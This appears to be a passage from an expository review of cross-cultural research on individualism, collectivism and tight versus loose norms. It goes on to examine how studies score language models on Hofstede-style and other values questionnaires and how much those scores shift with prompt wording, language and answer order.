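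Hofstede selected his questions from an existing staff survey. Schwartz started from a problem that he thinks every society has to solve, which is how independent people should be of their groups, and then picked values that express each answer. He surveyed mainly schoolteachers and university students, and asked about values in general instead of features of a job.

The two scales nevertheless rank countries similarly, with a correlation of 0.79 across 37 countries, according to the online supplementary materials for *Individualism-Collectivism*. Inglehart and Oyserman (2004) argue that Hofstede's, Schwartz's and some other measures all reflect one underlying thing, the priority people give to individual choice over the needs of survival. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle whether collectivists want order. A country could score high on embeddedness by rating family security extremely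 highly and social order only moderately. Embeddedness also overlaps with hierarchy, because Schwartz counts obedience towards embeddedness even though he scores the acceptance of unequal power separately.

Valuing order is also different from trusting the state to provide it. Across at least 72 countries, more embedded societies had more corruption in business, weaker rule of law and less effective governments, and spent less on health, unemployment and social security benefits. These correlations were all stronger than 0.5 and remained significant after Schwartz controlled for national wealth. In such a society, Amir might care a lot about order and still ask his uncle to speak to the neighbours, because he doesn't expect the police to help.

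Schwartz gives the familiar explanation that people rely on relatives where public institutions are weak, but he looks for its origins in the history of each territory's government. He used an index of how long and how fully each territory had its own functioning government between 1850 and 1950. Across averages for eight world regions, this index correlated at −0.78 with embeddedness. Embeddedness was also higher in ethnically diverse countries and where Islam was historically the main religion, and lower where Catholicism or Protestantism was. Together these factors accounted for 65 per cent of the differences in embeddedness among 77 cultural groups. Schwartz calls them causes because they came before the values he measured. This timing rules out some kinds of reverse influence, but other historical differences between the countries, such as how they were colonised, could produce a similar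 pattern.

### Tight and loose societies

Carlos knocks on the door because everybody knows the rule. That reason is closest to tightness, which is how strong a society's norms are and how strongly it punishes people for breaking them. The idea came from anthropology. In the 1960s, Pertti Pelto compared 21 traditional societies and found the Hutterites, a religious farming community, among the tightest and the !Kung of southern Africa among the loosest. He suspected that farming was one cause of tightness, because people need to coordinate to grow enough food.

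*Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand et al., 2011) studied 6,823 people in 33 nations, about half of them students. Participants rated six statements about their country, such as "People in this country almost always comply with social norms". Agreeing with one of them, that people have a great deal of freedom in deciding how to behave, counted towards looseness. To correct for people who agree with everything, the researchers compared each answer with the person's average answer to the whole survey.

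People in the same country gave fairly similar answers. Nationality explained 13 per cent of the variation in tightness, compared with the 4.2 per cent that Hofstede estimated for single answers to the IBM questions. The comparison slightly favours tightness, because a six-item scale contains less noise than a single question, and people describing the same country should agree more than people describing themselves.

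The reference-group effect could still hide differences if people used to strict norms see those norms as ordinary. However, some evidence that doesn't depend on opinion fits the scores. Public clocks were more accurate in tighter nations, and among the 11 nations with data on handedness, fewer people wrote with their left hand in the tighter ones.

Tightness correlated at −0.47 with Hofstede's individualism scores across 30 nations, so collectivist countries tend to be stricter. If the scores follow bell curves, the more collectivist of two countries will be the tighter one about two times in three. The table shows eight of the countries.

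| Country | Tightness | Hofstede's individualism |
|---|---|---|
| India | 11.0 | 48 |
| Singapore | 10.4 | 20 |
| Japan | 8.6 | 46 |
| China | 7.9 | 20 |
| Germany (former West) | 6.5 | 67 |
| France | 6.3 | 71 |
| United States | 5.1 | 91 |
| Brazil | 3.5 | 38 |

China and Singapore have the same individualism score, but Singapore is clearly tighter. India is tighter than both, although Hofstede scored it as more individualist. Brazil is more collectivist than the United States and also looser, but its tightness score may be less comparable because it was the only one of the 33 nations where the six statements failed a test of whether they worked the same way as elsewhere. The statements passed that test in Venezuela, which is even more collectivist on Hofstede's scale and scored only 3.7 for tightness. Hofstede scored Norway as individualist, but its tightness score of 9.5 is higher than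 Japan's. A company that based the strictness of its advice on collectivism would therefore give Venezuelan users stricter advice than Norwegian ones, even though Norway is much tighter.

Some of these scores are less reliable than others. The Norwegian participants all came from Bergen. The French sample was 111 people around Paris who had ties to English-speaking institutions and answered in English, so they may not have been typical of France.

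Strictness also varies within countries. *Where You Are Is Who You Are* lists Mississippi, Alabama and Arkansas among the tightest American states, and California and Oregon among the loosest. *Individual costs and community benefits* reports that tightness and collectivism correlate at only 0.23 across the states, or 0.37 without Hawaii.

Tight societies do not have to be hierarchical. The correlation between tightness and power distance was 0.42, and Gelfand and colleagues cite the traditional kibbutz, an Israeli collective settlement, as having both strict norms and a great deal of equality. Strict rules also do not mean that people are anxious about the unknown. Tightness was not significantly related to Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance, and the correlation (−0.27) was negative, where one might expect it to be positive. Clear rules may make life less worrying. Singapore, for example,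 is very tight and has the lowest uncertainty avoidance score of any country Hofstede ranked.

Another way to measure tightness is by how much people's answers to questions about norms vary. *Cultural tightness and scientific capacity* contrasts the six-statement scale with an index of this kind by the psychologist Irem Uz. The spread of answers measures only how much people agree, so a community that agrees almost anything is allowed would look as tight as one that agrees on strict rules.

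### Why some societies are stricter

Gelfand and colleagues think that societies become tight when they face threats such as floods, famine, disease or invasion, because people then need to coordinate and strict norms help them do it. After controlling for national wealth, they found that tighter nations had suffered more natural disasters (a correlation of 0.47), more territorial threats from neighbours between 1918 and 2001 (0.41), and more disease in the past (0.36). The largest correlation, 0.77, was with population density in 1500, but it comes from only 11 nations.

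There are exceptions. Israel has fought several wars with its neighbours but scores only 3.1 for tightness. The Netherlands is crowded, and much of it would flood without dykes, but it scores 3.3. Gelfand and colleagues say that danger only makes tightness more likely, and that influence probably runs in both directions. For instance, a government that already controls the press can use a foreign threat to justify stricter rules.

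Tightness and collectivism differ more clearly in their relation to wealth. Richer countries are usually more individualist, but tightness had almost no correlation with national income (0.05). If a poor country grows rich, we might expect its people to become more individualist without expecting its norms to loosen.

People in tighter nations also agreed more strongly that the most important responsibility of government is to maintain order. The correlation was 0.61, but it rests on 18 nations, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. After controlling for wealth, the researchers found that the desire for order was related to tightness but not to collectivism. This is probably the most direct evidence against treating collectivism as a preference for order. It doesn't show that people in tight nations trust their governments. They may want the state to keep order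 because they think it is failing to.

The evidence is mixed on whether people in tight societies follow rules more readily. *Individual costs and community benefits* reports that tighter countries had lower rates of infection and death from COVID-19, and that Americans who thought their state had strict norms were more likely to take precautions. But *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, which used tightness scores for 42 countries, found that efforts to change behaviour through social norms did not produce more conformity in tighter countries. People may follow the norms they grew up with but ignore a new one that a researcher tells them about.

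### What people find inappropriate in 90 societies

Asking whether a country is strict doesn't show what it is strict about. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) describes a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate certain behaviours are in different situations. The researchers combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing, kissing, eating and using a mobile phone, with ten situations, such as a funeral, a library, a bus and a party, to produce 150 everyday norms. Each participant rated a random selection of these norms from 1 ("extremely inappropriate") to 6 ("extremely appropriate"). The main analysis used the 17,288 people in 71 societies who had answered by a deadline set in advance.

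People mostly agreed in their ratings. Shouting in anger, cursing and arguing were rated among the lowest overall, and talking and eating among the highest. Job interviews and funerals were the strictest settings, and parks and parties the most relaxed. The ratings varied far more between situations than between societies.

The researchers also asked some participants to choose, from a list, the main problem that a person who disapproved of each behaviour would have with it. The answers were again very similar across societies. Participants tended to see kissing in a job interview as vulgar, laughing out loud in a library as inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema as senseless.

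Societies differed in how much these objections mattered. To explain this, the researchers used moral foundations theory, which distinguishes concerns that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) from concerns that hold groups together (loyalty, authority and purity). Participants answered nine dilemmas that set one kind of concern against the other, such as whether it is better to cause somebody pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Societies that gave more weight to protecting individuals scored higher on what the researchers call individualistic morality. Sweden scored highest, at 1.3, and Ethiopia lowest, at −1.9.

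Societies with a more individualistic morality were more permissive. The average rating rose by 0.28 for each point on the morality scale, which implies a rating about 0.9 points higher in Sweden than in Ethiopia on the six-point scale. The difference was larger for vulgar behaviour, such as kissing in public, and smaller for inconsiderate behaviour, such as making noise in a library.

Differences in individualistic morality accounted for 57 per cent of the differences in overall permissiveness, a correlation of about 0.75. Collectivism may therefore imply strictness, but the dilemmas put loyalty to one's kin on the same side as respect for authority, tradition and religious rules, so a low score could reflect any of them. Scores also correlated at −0.83 with the strength of people's religious belief. Perhaps devout societies disapprove of more things, and strong family duty on its own makes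 little difference. The survey can't separate these explanations. Its samples were also far from representative, with an average age of 27 and a majority of students, although their answers about religion and personal freedom matched those from representative surveys fairly well.

### Norms now and twenty years ago

Gelfand and colleagues had asked about 12 of the same behaviours in the same ten situations between 2000 and 2003, so the new survey could measure change in 22 societies. The table shows some of the results, with the average change on the six-point scale in the middle column.

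| Behaviour | Change in rating | Societies where it became more acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59% |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 41% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

Norms became more permissive overall, but only by 0.03 of a point once the researchers adjusted for participants' age and gender. That average combines larger changes in both directions. Arguing became less acceptable in 19 of the 22 societies. If the world is becoming more individualist and individualists argue freely, arguing should have become more acceptable. But the question was about arguing in places like buses and restaurants, so people may have pictured a loud quarrel. Their answers are weak evidence of whether they would mind a colleague quietly pointing out a mistake.

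Norms became somewhat stricter for the behaviours that people considered most vulgar. The researchers had expected people to become more tolerant of vulgar behaviour, because they thought purity was losing importance. The researchers suggest that people now see vulgarity as harmful because it offends others. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it only after seeing the results. With only two surveys, 20 years apart, they also cannot tell whether norms changed steadily.

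### How people respond to rule-breaking

Two societies can have the same rule and enforce it differently. Metanorms are norms about how to respond when somebody breaks a norm. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson et al., 2021) examines metanorms among the same 22,863 people whose answers Gerlach and Eriksson used to test Hofstede's questionnaire.

*The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* describes one of the violations, which was shown as a short animation. Four coloured triangles take turns collecting small circles from a shared pile, one at a time, until the purple triangle takes all the rest. Participants rated how appropriate this was, and how appropriate it would be for others to confront the offender, avoid it, or gossip about it. Triangles have no age, rank or family, so participants everywhere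 judged the same act. But those details might matter most in real life, where a person who would confront a greedy stranger might say nothing to a greedy uncle.

In every country, people considered sanctions more appropriate when they disapproved more of a violation. People in different countries preferred different sanctions. Where people were less accepting of physical confrontation and shunning, they tended to be more accepting of gossip. These preferences were similar across violations, so they seem to be fairly general habits of judgement.

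This makes it misleading to rank countries on a single scale from lenient to punitive. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that gossip and exclusion carry less risk of retaliation than confrontation, because the punisher doesn't have to face the offender. They are also harder for an outsider to notice. A new employee who arrives late every morning might conclude that nobody minds, while her colleagues complain about her over lunch. Those colleagues could truthfully agree with the tightness statement that others will "strongly disapprove" of inappropriate behaviour, one of six such statements, even though none of them has ever confronted her.

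The participants, who were mostly students, rated what would be appropriate, which may differ from what they would do.

### Which measure predicts what people expect

The best measure depends on what one wants to predict. For predicting whether people expect the government to maintain order, tightness has the best evidence, though it comes from few countries. Embeddedness includes order among its values but mixes it with family duty and tradition. Hofstede's individualism scale is a poor substitute for either because its questions are not about order and its link with tightness is too weak to support firm conclusions about any particular country.

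Individualistic morality may be a better predictor than tightness of which everyday behaviours people will accept. In the newer survey, it correlated at about 0.75 with how permissive people's ratings were. In the earlier study, tightness correlated at 0.55 with how many behaviours people considered inappropriate. The two studies covered different countries, so this isn't a fair comparison. The newer survey also asked participants how tight their society was, but its published analysis did not use those answers. Comparing the two measures in the same 71 societies would be a much better test.

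Neither of them shows how people will enforce a rule. Finding that out requires asking about gossip, avoidance and confrontation separately. For a particular act, the setting matters more than the country. For example, knowing that someone is in a library is a better guide to whether she should laugh out loud than knowing that she is in Pakistan.

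## Giving the questionnaires to language models

Engineers used Hofstede's scores to design how machines behave long before machines could answer his questionnaire. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018) describes an early virtual character whose designers adapted its gestures and facial expressions to national-level data about culture. A later project used Hofstede's dimensions to decide how a robot should move and speak at a first meeting. Its developers also used video recordings of people from the same country meeting for the first time, so they did not have to work out a greeting from scores alone. More recently, *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (2026) gives each simulated citizen cultural values drawn at random around their country's Hofstede scores.

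Since 2023, researchers have also given values questionnaires to language models and calculated scores from their answers. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first such tests, in which Yong Cao and colleagues (2023) gave Hofstede's survey to a single GPT model in five languages. Masoud and colleagues later used the VSM 2013 and found that GPT-4's answers matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

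CDEval (2024), a standard test by Wang and colleagues, replaced the survey questions with short scenarios. The model chooses between two acceptable actions, and its score is the share of choices that fall on one side. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports an early warning about this format. When CDEval's developers spot-checked GPT-4's free-form answers, five of six favoured neither side. Developers have since replaced the models tested, so these first results are out of date, but most later studies follow much the same procedure.

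### From a survey question to a score

James Luther and Donald Brown, of the University of Virginia, published two studies of this kind in December 2025. The first, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), tested four models from OpenAI and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

They began by rewording the VSM 2013, which asks respondents about themselves, because a chatbot may refuse to answer such questions. "Do you feel" became "Does the average person feel", and each question ended with an instruction to reply only with a number. This somewhat changes what the questions measure, since what someone wants from a job may differ from what they believe most people want.

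Luther and Brown then used cultural prompting, giving each model a standing instruction that it was an average person, an average person from the United States, or an average person from China. They used all three versions in English and in Simplified Chinese, which gave six conditions for each model.

They ran the questionnaire 20 times in each condition. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to 2 so that the answers would vary as people's do. But 20 runs of one model don't provide as much independent evidence as answers from 20 people. In their own study, Didenko and colleagues ran most models 30 times on each scenario and got almost the same choice every time. They calculate that counting every run as a separate observation would have made their margins of error about 5.5 times too small.

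Luther and Brown then averaged the answers and applied Hofstede's formulas. They chose the constants so that the results of all 36 conditions would fill the range from 0 to 100 or, where that was impossible, centre on 50. A model's score therefore depends partly on which other models they tested. Finally, they added up the gaps between each model's six scores and a country's. They called a total of up to 90 strong alignment and one between 90 and 120 soft alignment.

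A language model's individualism score can change a lot when one answer changes by a single step. Suppose a model always answers 2 to item 01 (free time), 2 to item 04 (job security), 1 to item 06 (interesting work) and 3 to item 09 (a job that family and friends respect). With Luther and Brown's constant of 11.5, the score is 35 × (2 − 2) + 35 × (3 − 1) + 11.5 = 81.5. If the model now calls a respected job "very important" (2) instead of "of moderate importance" (3), the score drops to 46.5. That 35-point drop is larger than the published gap between India and China. In a survey of people, everyone would have to change their answer by a step to move the score that far, whereas a small change in the prompt can be enough for a model that gives the same answer on every run.

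### GPT and DeepSeek models as Americans and Chinese

The table shows Luther and Brown's individualism scores. The first three columns of numbers come from English prompts. The last two give the difference between the American and Chinese roles' scores in each language. The constant does not affect this difference. Hofstede's published scores for the two countries differ by 71 points.

| Model | No country | American | Chinese | Gap in English | Gap in Chinese |
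|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85 | 86.75 | −6 | 92.75 | 50.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 104.25 | 106 | 43 | 63 | 31.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 55.25 | 9.75 | 45.5 | −17.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78 | 81.5 | 46.5 | 35 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4 | 51.75 | 53.5 | 34.25 | 19.25 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 51.75 | 43 | 8.75 | 14 |

In English, all six models gave more individualist answers as an American than as a Chinese person, so they seem to have picked up the direction of the difference Hofstede found. The size of the gap varied. GPT-5 exaggerated it, GPT-4o almost missed it, and GPT-4.1's gap of 35 points equals a one-step change in the answer to one question. In Chinese, the gap was smaller for five of the six models. DeepSeek-V3 reversed it, scoring 97.25 when it answered in Chinese as a Chinese person. Over all six dimensions together, those answers were closer to the United States' scores than any other set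 of answers in the study.

When GPT-5 answered as a Chinese person, it scored −6 in English and 48.25 in Chinese. China's published score is 20. A developer measuring how collectivist GPT-5 is in this role would get quite different results depending on the language.

Luther and Brown conclude that the models lean towards the United States, including those made in China. Only GPT-4.1, prompted in Chinese with no country named, reached a strong alignment with China. This lean is probably real, since other researchers have found it with other questionnaires. The distances are much less reliable. GPT-5's default score of 85 is 6 points from Hofstede's American score of 91, but it would be 25 points from Minkov's newer figure of 60. A program that answered 2 to every question would score exactly the constant on each dimension, because the formulas subtract answers from one another. With the constants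 used here, it would be 187 points from the United States and 192 from China. GPT-4, prompted in English with no country named, was 191.75 points from the United States, which is no closer than that program.

In their second study, *The American Ghost in the Machine*, the researchers ran 50 surveys per condition instead of 20 and chose new constants. Both studies tested five of the same models without naming a country. Of these, GPT-4 was not close to the United States in either study. The table gives the total distance from the United States for the other four.

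| Model | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.5 | 97.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.25 | 52.13 |
| GPT-5 | 76.75 | 87.13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 155 | 107.79 |

DeepSeek-V3 went from the most American of the four models to the third most American, and GPT-4.1's distance fell by almost a third. Nothing suggests that the models' values had changed. The constants, the number of runs and chance could all have contributed.

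The second study also tested Claude Opus 4, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large, and used cultural prompts for six countries. *The American Ghost in the Machine* reports that naming the country reduced the total distance for seven of the eight models, but increased it by 27 per cent for Llama 3.1. When told to answer as a French person, all eight models came closer to the American scores than to the French ones, and they seem to have answered as a generic Westerner. One likely reason is that the models gave democratic countries low power distance, whereas Hofstede's score for France is high.

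For 10 of the 24 questions, the average answer hardly varied between models and countries, with a range of less than 1.05 on the five-point scale. Most of the differences on each dimension came from one or two questions. So when a model appears to become more collectivist, it may only be rating a respected job or job security differently.

Sukiennik and colleagues tested ten older models in 20 national roles and 20 languages, and found that the scores for all countries clustered near the middle of the scale. A country whose own scores are moderate would therefore look well represented by accident. To correct for this, they divided each country's average distance from the 20-country average by the models' average error for that country. Guessing the 20-country average for every country would give a ratio of exactly 1. The United States had a ratio of 1.99 and Germany 1.13, but the models did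 worse than that guess for 15 of the 20 countries, with Bangladesh lowest at 0.59. The unknown constants may account for part of the error.

The two groups of researchers disagree about individualism. *The American Ghost in the Machine* found that it matched the published scores better than any other dimension, while Sukiennik and colleagues found it harder to match than power distance. They used different models, countries and measures of fit, which may explain much of the disagreement. But nobody can yet say that these tests are most trustworthy on individualism.

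Researchers also disagree about whether prompting a model in a country's own language helps. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that it can significantly improve the match with that country's opinions. In Luther and Brown's first study, switching from English to Chinese brought the models 15 per cent closer to China, but assigning them a Chinese role in English brought them 30 per cent closer. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to search for better cultural prompts and found that the gains were uneven and depended heavily on the wording.

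### Horizontal and vertical collectivism

A single score cannot show whether a model that gives collectivist answers treats people as equals or defers to authority. *Unveiling Cultural Cognition in AI* (Tang, Zeng and Dong, 2025) therefore gave 11 models a 32-item questionnaire built on Triandis's four types. Each type has eight items answered from 1 to 5, so its score can range from 8 to 40, with 24 as neutral.

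With no nationality assigned, GPT-4o mini scored 39 on horizontal collectivism and 34 on horizontal individualism. All seven commercial models scored above neutral on overall individualism, and six also did on overall collectivism. Scoring above neutral on both looks more like a tendency to agree with the questionnaire's statements than a set of values.

There is strong evidence for such a habit. Didenko and colleagues describe research by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Many questionnaires pair ordinary items with reversed ones, such as "I enjoy working alone" and "I dislike working alone". People who agree with the first kind tend to disagree with the second, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Among the models, the correlations were between 0.61 and 0.81, so those that agreed more with one kind also agreed more with its opposite. Meyer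 and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 per cent of the variation in models' answers to this kind of response bias, compared with 9 to 16 per cent in people's. Hofstede's formulas partly cancel out a habit of agreeing, but the scores that Tang and colleagues used do not.

The researchers also had the models play people from eight countries. GPT-4o gave plausible results. Its American character scored 90 out of 100 on horizontal individualism, and its Japanese character scored 60. On vertical collectivism, its Indian character scored 82 and its Australian character 55. Other models did worse. Qwen2.5's Chinese character scored higher than its American one on all four types, including both kinds of individualism. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Chinese character was more independent than its American one and less inclined to share and cooperate.

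Tang and colleagues conclude that the models capture real differences between cultures, and cite Hofstede's individualism scores in support. But one scale can't confirm a pattern across four types. For example, nine of the 11 models gave their Japanese character a higher score for vertical collectivism than their American one, but Noda and colleagues describe a comparison of real people's answers to similar questions in which the Americans scored higher. The models apparently reproduced Japan's reputation rather than the way Japanese people fill in questionnaires. That might even be the better answer if the reputation is right and the questionnaires are misleading, but it would then be better by some standard other than the questionnaire.

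### Statements from real debates

Survey items about an ideal job have little to do with what users usually discuss with chatbots. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) collected statements from Kialo, a website where people debate questions such as whether organ donation should be mandatory. They kept 281 that were relevant to at least one of Hofstede's dimensions, including 116 relevant to individualism. Each statement received a score from −2 to +2 for what agreeing with it implied. Agreeing with mandatory organ donation, for example, counted as −2 on individualism.

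Two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5, then wrote arguments for and against each statement before agreeing or disagreeing with it. The researchers' main conclusion is that models reflect the values of the country where they were developed. This seems to contradict Luther and Brown, who found that DeepSeek's models leaned towards the United States.

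Much of the contradiction arises because Negru and colleagues based their main comparison only on statements that the American and Chinese models had answered differently. If two groups of friends agree about 100 films and disagree about 16, comparing only those 16 will make their tastes look completely different. With all the relevant statements included, and each model answering in its developers' language, the individualism averages were 0.15 for GPT-4.1, 0.35 for Llama 3, and 0.13 for both Chinese models. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average gap between the American and Chinese pairs is only 3 points. In English, DeepSeek-R1 was slightly more individualist than GPT-4.1. Negru and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 departs from the published Chinese scores on several dimensions and that Qwen fits them better.

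The four models that answered the questionnaires also scored the statements. Four people checked a sample, and their median ratings were fairly close to the models'. But any two of these people differed by an average of 1.2 points on the individualism statements, which is a lot on a scale from −2 to +2. It is often unclear which answer is the individualist one. For example, someone might support mandatory organ donation out of duty to the group, or because they may need a kidney themselves.

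The dataset is still useful because real debates are closer to what users ask about, but it gives little evidence of a national difference in individualism.

### Stability, extrapolation and steering

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind this kind of research. The first, stability, is that a model's cultural leaning stays the same when the format of the test changes. The second, extrapolability, is that a model which matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others. The third, steerability, is that a prompt can reliably make a model answer like people from a given culture. The paper tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

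To test stability, they used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center polls. They reversed the order of the answers, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the text of the answer. Neither change affects what the question means, but all five models gave significantly different answers.

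To judge the size of these shifts, Khan and colleagues put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of the distance between two neighbouring answers. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that, so a researcher could report a cultural difference that came entirely from the order of the options. The 0.114 figure comes from GlobalOpinionQA, but if a single individualism item on Hofstede's VSM 2013 questionnaire shifted by the same proportion of its scale, the country score would move by about 16 points.

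In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues studied the models' choices instead of their opinions. They took job applicants' cover letters from a set of 813 and had GPT-4o rewrite each in two versions, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. This gave 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The models then judged the letters. The researchers varied four things about the task: whether the model compared two letters or rated each separately, whether it gave reasons first, whether the scale had four, five or six options, and whether the model played a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant.

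The instability varied across cultural dimensions. For individualism, the number of options and the role both had significant effects, but the role's was far larger. Asking for reasons had its largest effect on long-term orientation. Preferences about power distance barely changed.

This experiment is closer to real use than a survey, but not all the changes were as trivial as the researchers suggest. Only the hiring manager's prompt described the organisation as "focused on improvement and progress". A sensible human reader might also prefer different letters as a manager and as a coach, and GPT-4o may have written some versions better than others. Still, the shifts show that a preference measured in one setup may not hold in another.

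To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues had the models answer the VSM 2013 as people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer. Groups based on only one or two dimensions matched the six-dimension groups little better than chance. A model that resembles Japan on individualism might therefore resemble Brazil on everything else. But the published human scores gave the same result, so the problem lies at least as much in the dimensions as in the models.

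To test steerability, they told the models to answer as a typical person from each of 15 countries. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. The ratio was still 1.94 after software had improved the prompt using half of the questions. The Nigerian average would have been a better guide to German opinion than a model answering as a German. Part of this gap is expected, because a country's average usually falls between two answers, while a model has to choose one. Many individual Germans would also be further from the German average than the Nigerian average is.

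Khan and colleagues also showed that a finding can depend on a single answer option. Other researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o showed such preferences when Khan and colleagues asked it to choose between saving people from two countries without offering a neutral answer, but when they added "no preference", it chose that every time.

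They say their results should not be taken to mean that cultural tests are "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and try to disprove their own findings before publishing them.

### Tests of newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated this whole study on newer models, but several later studies cover parts of it. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. In 49 of 117 cases (42 per cent), the noise in a model's answers, from random variation and from rewording the prompt, was larger than the differences between models. Switching from a neutral tone to a friendly or combative one moved one model 2.4 units on a map of world cultures, about the distance between some countries on that map.

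This supports Khan and colleagues on stability, but most of the 12 models were small or old. The noise is also measured against the differences between models, so it looks large whenever the models really are similar. They were similar in one respect, since all ten that answered enough questions landed in the self-expression half of the map. The broad Western lean was therefore clear despite the noise, but the noise made the models' exact positions unreliable.

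Asseri and Asseri found more encouraging results with JEV, a model released in September 2026 that gives a probability for each answer and never writes text. The same request produced almost the same answer every time, and the difference between the Saudi and American personas kept its direction across eight versions of the request. In English, the gap in individualism was 73.6 points, close to the published 66, and in Arabic it was 54.1. However, the gap in long-term orientation was in the wrong direction, and changing a persona's age shifted the answers about as much as changing its nationality.

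*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) tried six wordings, which added measurable variation, but less than the subject of the questions and the kind of population did. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models, including GPT-5, 224 scenarios that varied the topic and the model's role. Eleven of the models also answered in Russian and at a second temperature. The scores sometimes shifted by more than a fifth of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. This result may not apply to individualism, because the scenarios measure religious versus secular values and obedience versus personal freedom.

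### Can better tests repair the method?

Defenders of these tests can accept most of the criticism and reply that it calls for better testing. If the order of the options matters, researchers can use both orders and average the results, and they can try many wordings if wording matters too. Running the same prompt more often does not help much, because the same order and wording affect the answers each time.

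The work on JEV shows that this can succeed for a limited purpose. A researcher who compares a model's Saudi answers with its American answers, under many wordings, can learn something stable about how that model distinguishes the two. Ranking models against one another also looks feasible, but a stable ranking can be misleading. In the scenarios of Didenko and colleagues, the answer that counted towards the score was the second option in about nine out of ten cases where they could identify it, and they did not vary the order in the main test. A model that tends to pick the second option regardless of its content would score high in every topic, role and language, and so keep its rank. Didenko and colleagues found no substantial effect of order in an earlier pilot, but they did not keep its details. They plan to repeat part of the test with the options swapped.

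A more ambitious solution is to drop the fixed answers. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) asked five models to answer survey questions as people from Bangladesh, Germany and the United States. They compared the usual options, the same options reversed, open questions that demanded a clear stance, and open questions that let the model write freely. Reversing the options alone could change the results substantially. In English, GPT-4o matched the Bangladeshi answers on eight of ten World Values Survey questions in the original order, but on four in the reverse order.

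Kabir and colleagues argue that models match cultures better when they don't have to choose an option. Their main evidence is that, with prompts in the local language, the usual format gave the best match in only 3 of 15 combinations of model and country. But they compared four formats, so each would give the best match in about 4 of the 15 if the format made no difference. With English prompts, the usual format gave the best match in 5 of 15.

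The results for Hofstede's questions are also mixed. In English, writing freely improved the match with the United States for GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2, but it worsened the match with Bangladesh for three of the four. Perhaps models fall back on American assumptions when they write freely. Kabir and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of Hofstede's unpublished constants by comparing only the order of a country's six scores, but each dimension has its own constant, and changing one can still change the order.

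Open answers have to be converted into numbers. Kabir and colleagues used GPT-4o for this and agreed with it in 96 per cent of a sample of 200 answers. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, instead had models imagine surveying ten random people about a topic, with the language of the prompt as the only clue to the country. A range of opinions fits the idea of a culture better than a single answer does, because people in every country disagree. But when they repeated the questions with varied prompts, the models' answers were less consistent, especially outside English, than repeated samples of real respondents, which correlated at between 0.66 and 0.84. The models they tested were fairly old, with GPT-4o among the newest.

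These repairs don't supply the missing constants or make the VSM 2013 more reliable than it is among people. They also leave open whether a model's questionnaire answers are related to the rest of its behaviour. Didenko and colleagues cite STONIC, a study that compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with what the same models wrote when they completed a situation in their own words. It used Schwartz's values, not Hofstede's, and only models whose inner workings are public. Across the 14 models for which a comparison was possible, the typical correlation was 0.04. In other research that Didenko and colleagues cite, models' expressed values correlated at less than 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task.

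## Testing the advice models give to people in different countries

Survey questions are very different from what people ask chatbots, so researchers have begun giving models personal problems, such as whether to move abroad when ageing parents need help, and scoring the advice.

Models' answers to values questionnaires are a poor guide to the advice they give. For *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), Huang, Qin and colleagues collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice on work, money, study, relationships and ethics. Models wrote possible actions for each post, each reflecting one of Schwartz's ten basic values, and ten models then chose from sets of four. Their choices correlated at only 0.32 with their questionnaire answers. The 47 Americans who did both tasks were only slightly more consistent, at 0.41. Rewording the prompt also changed the models' questionnaire scores more than their choices.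 *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in six models, using 132 scenarios that cover 12 cultures.

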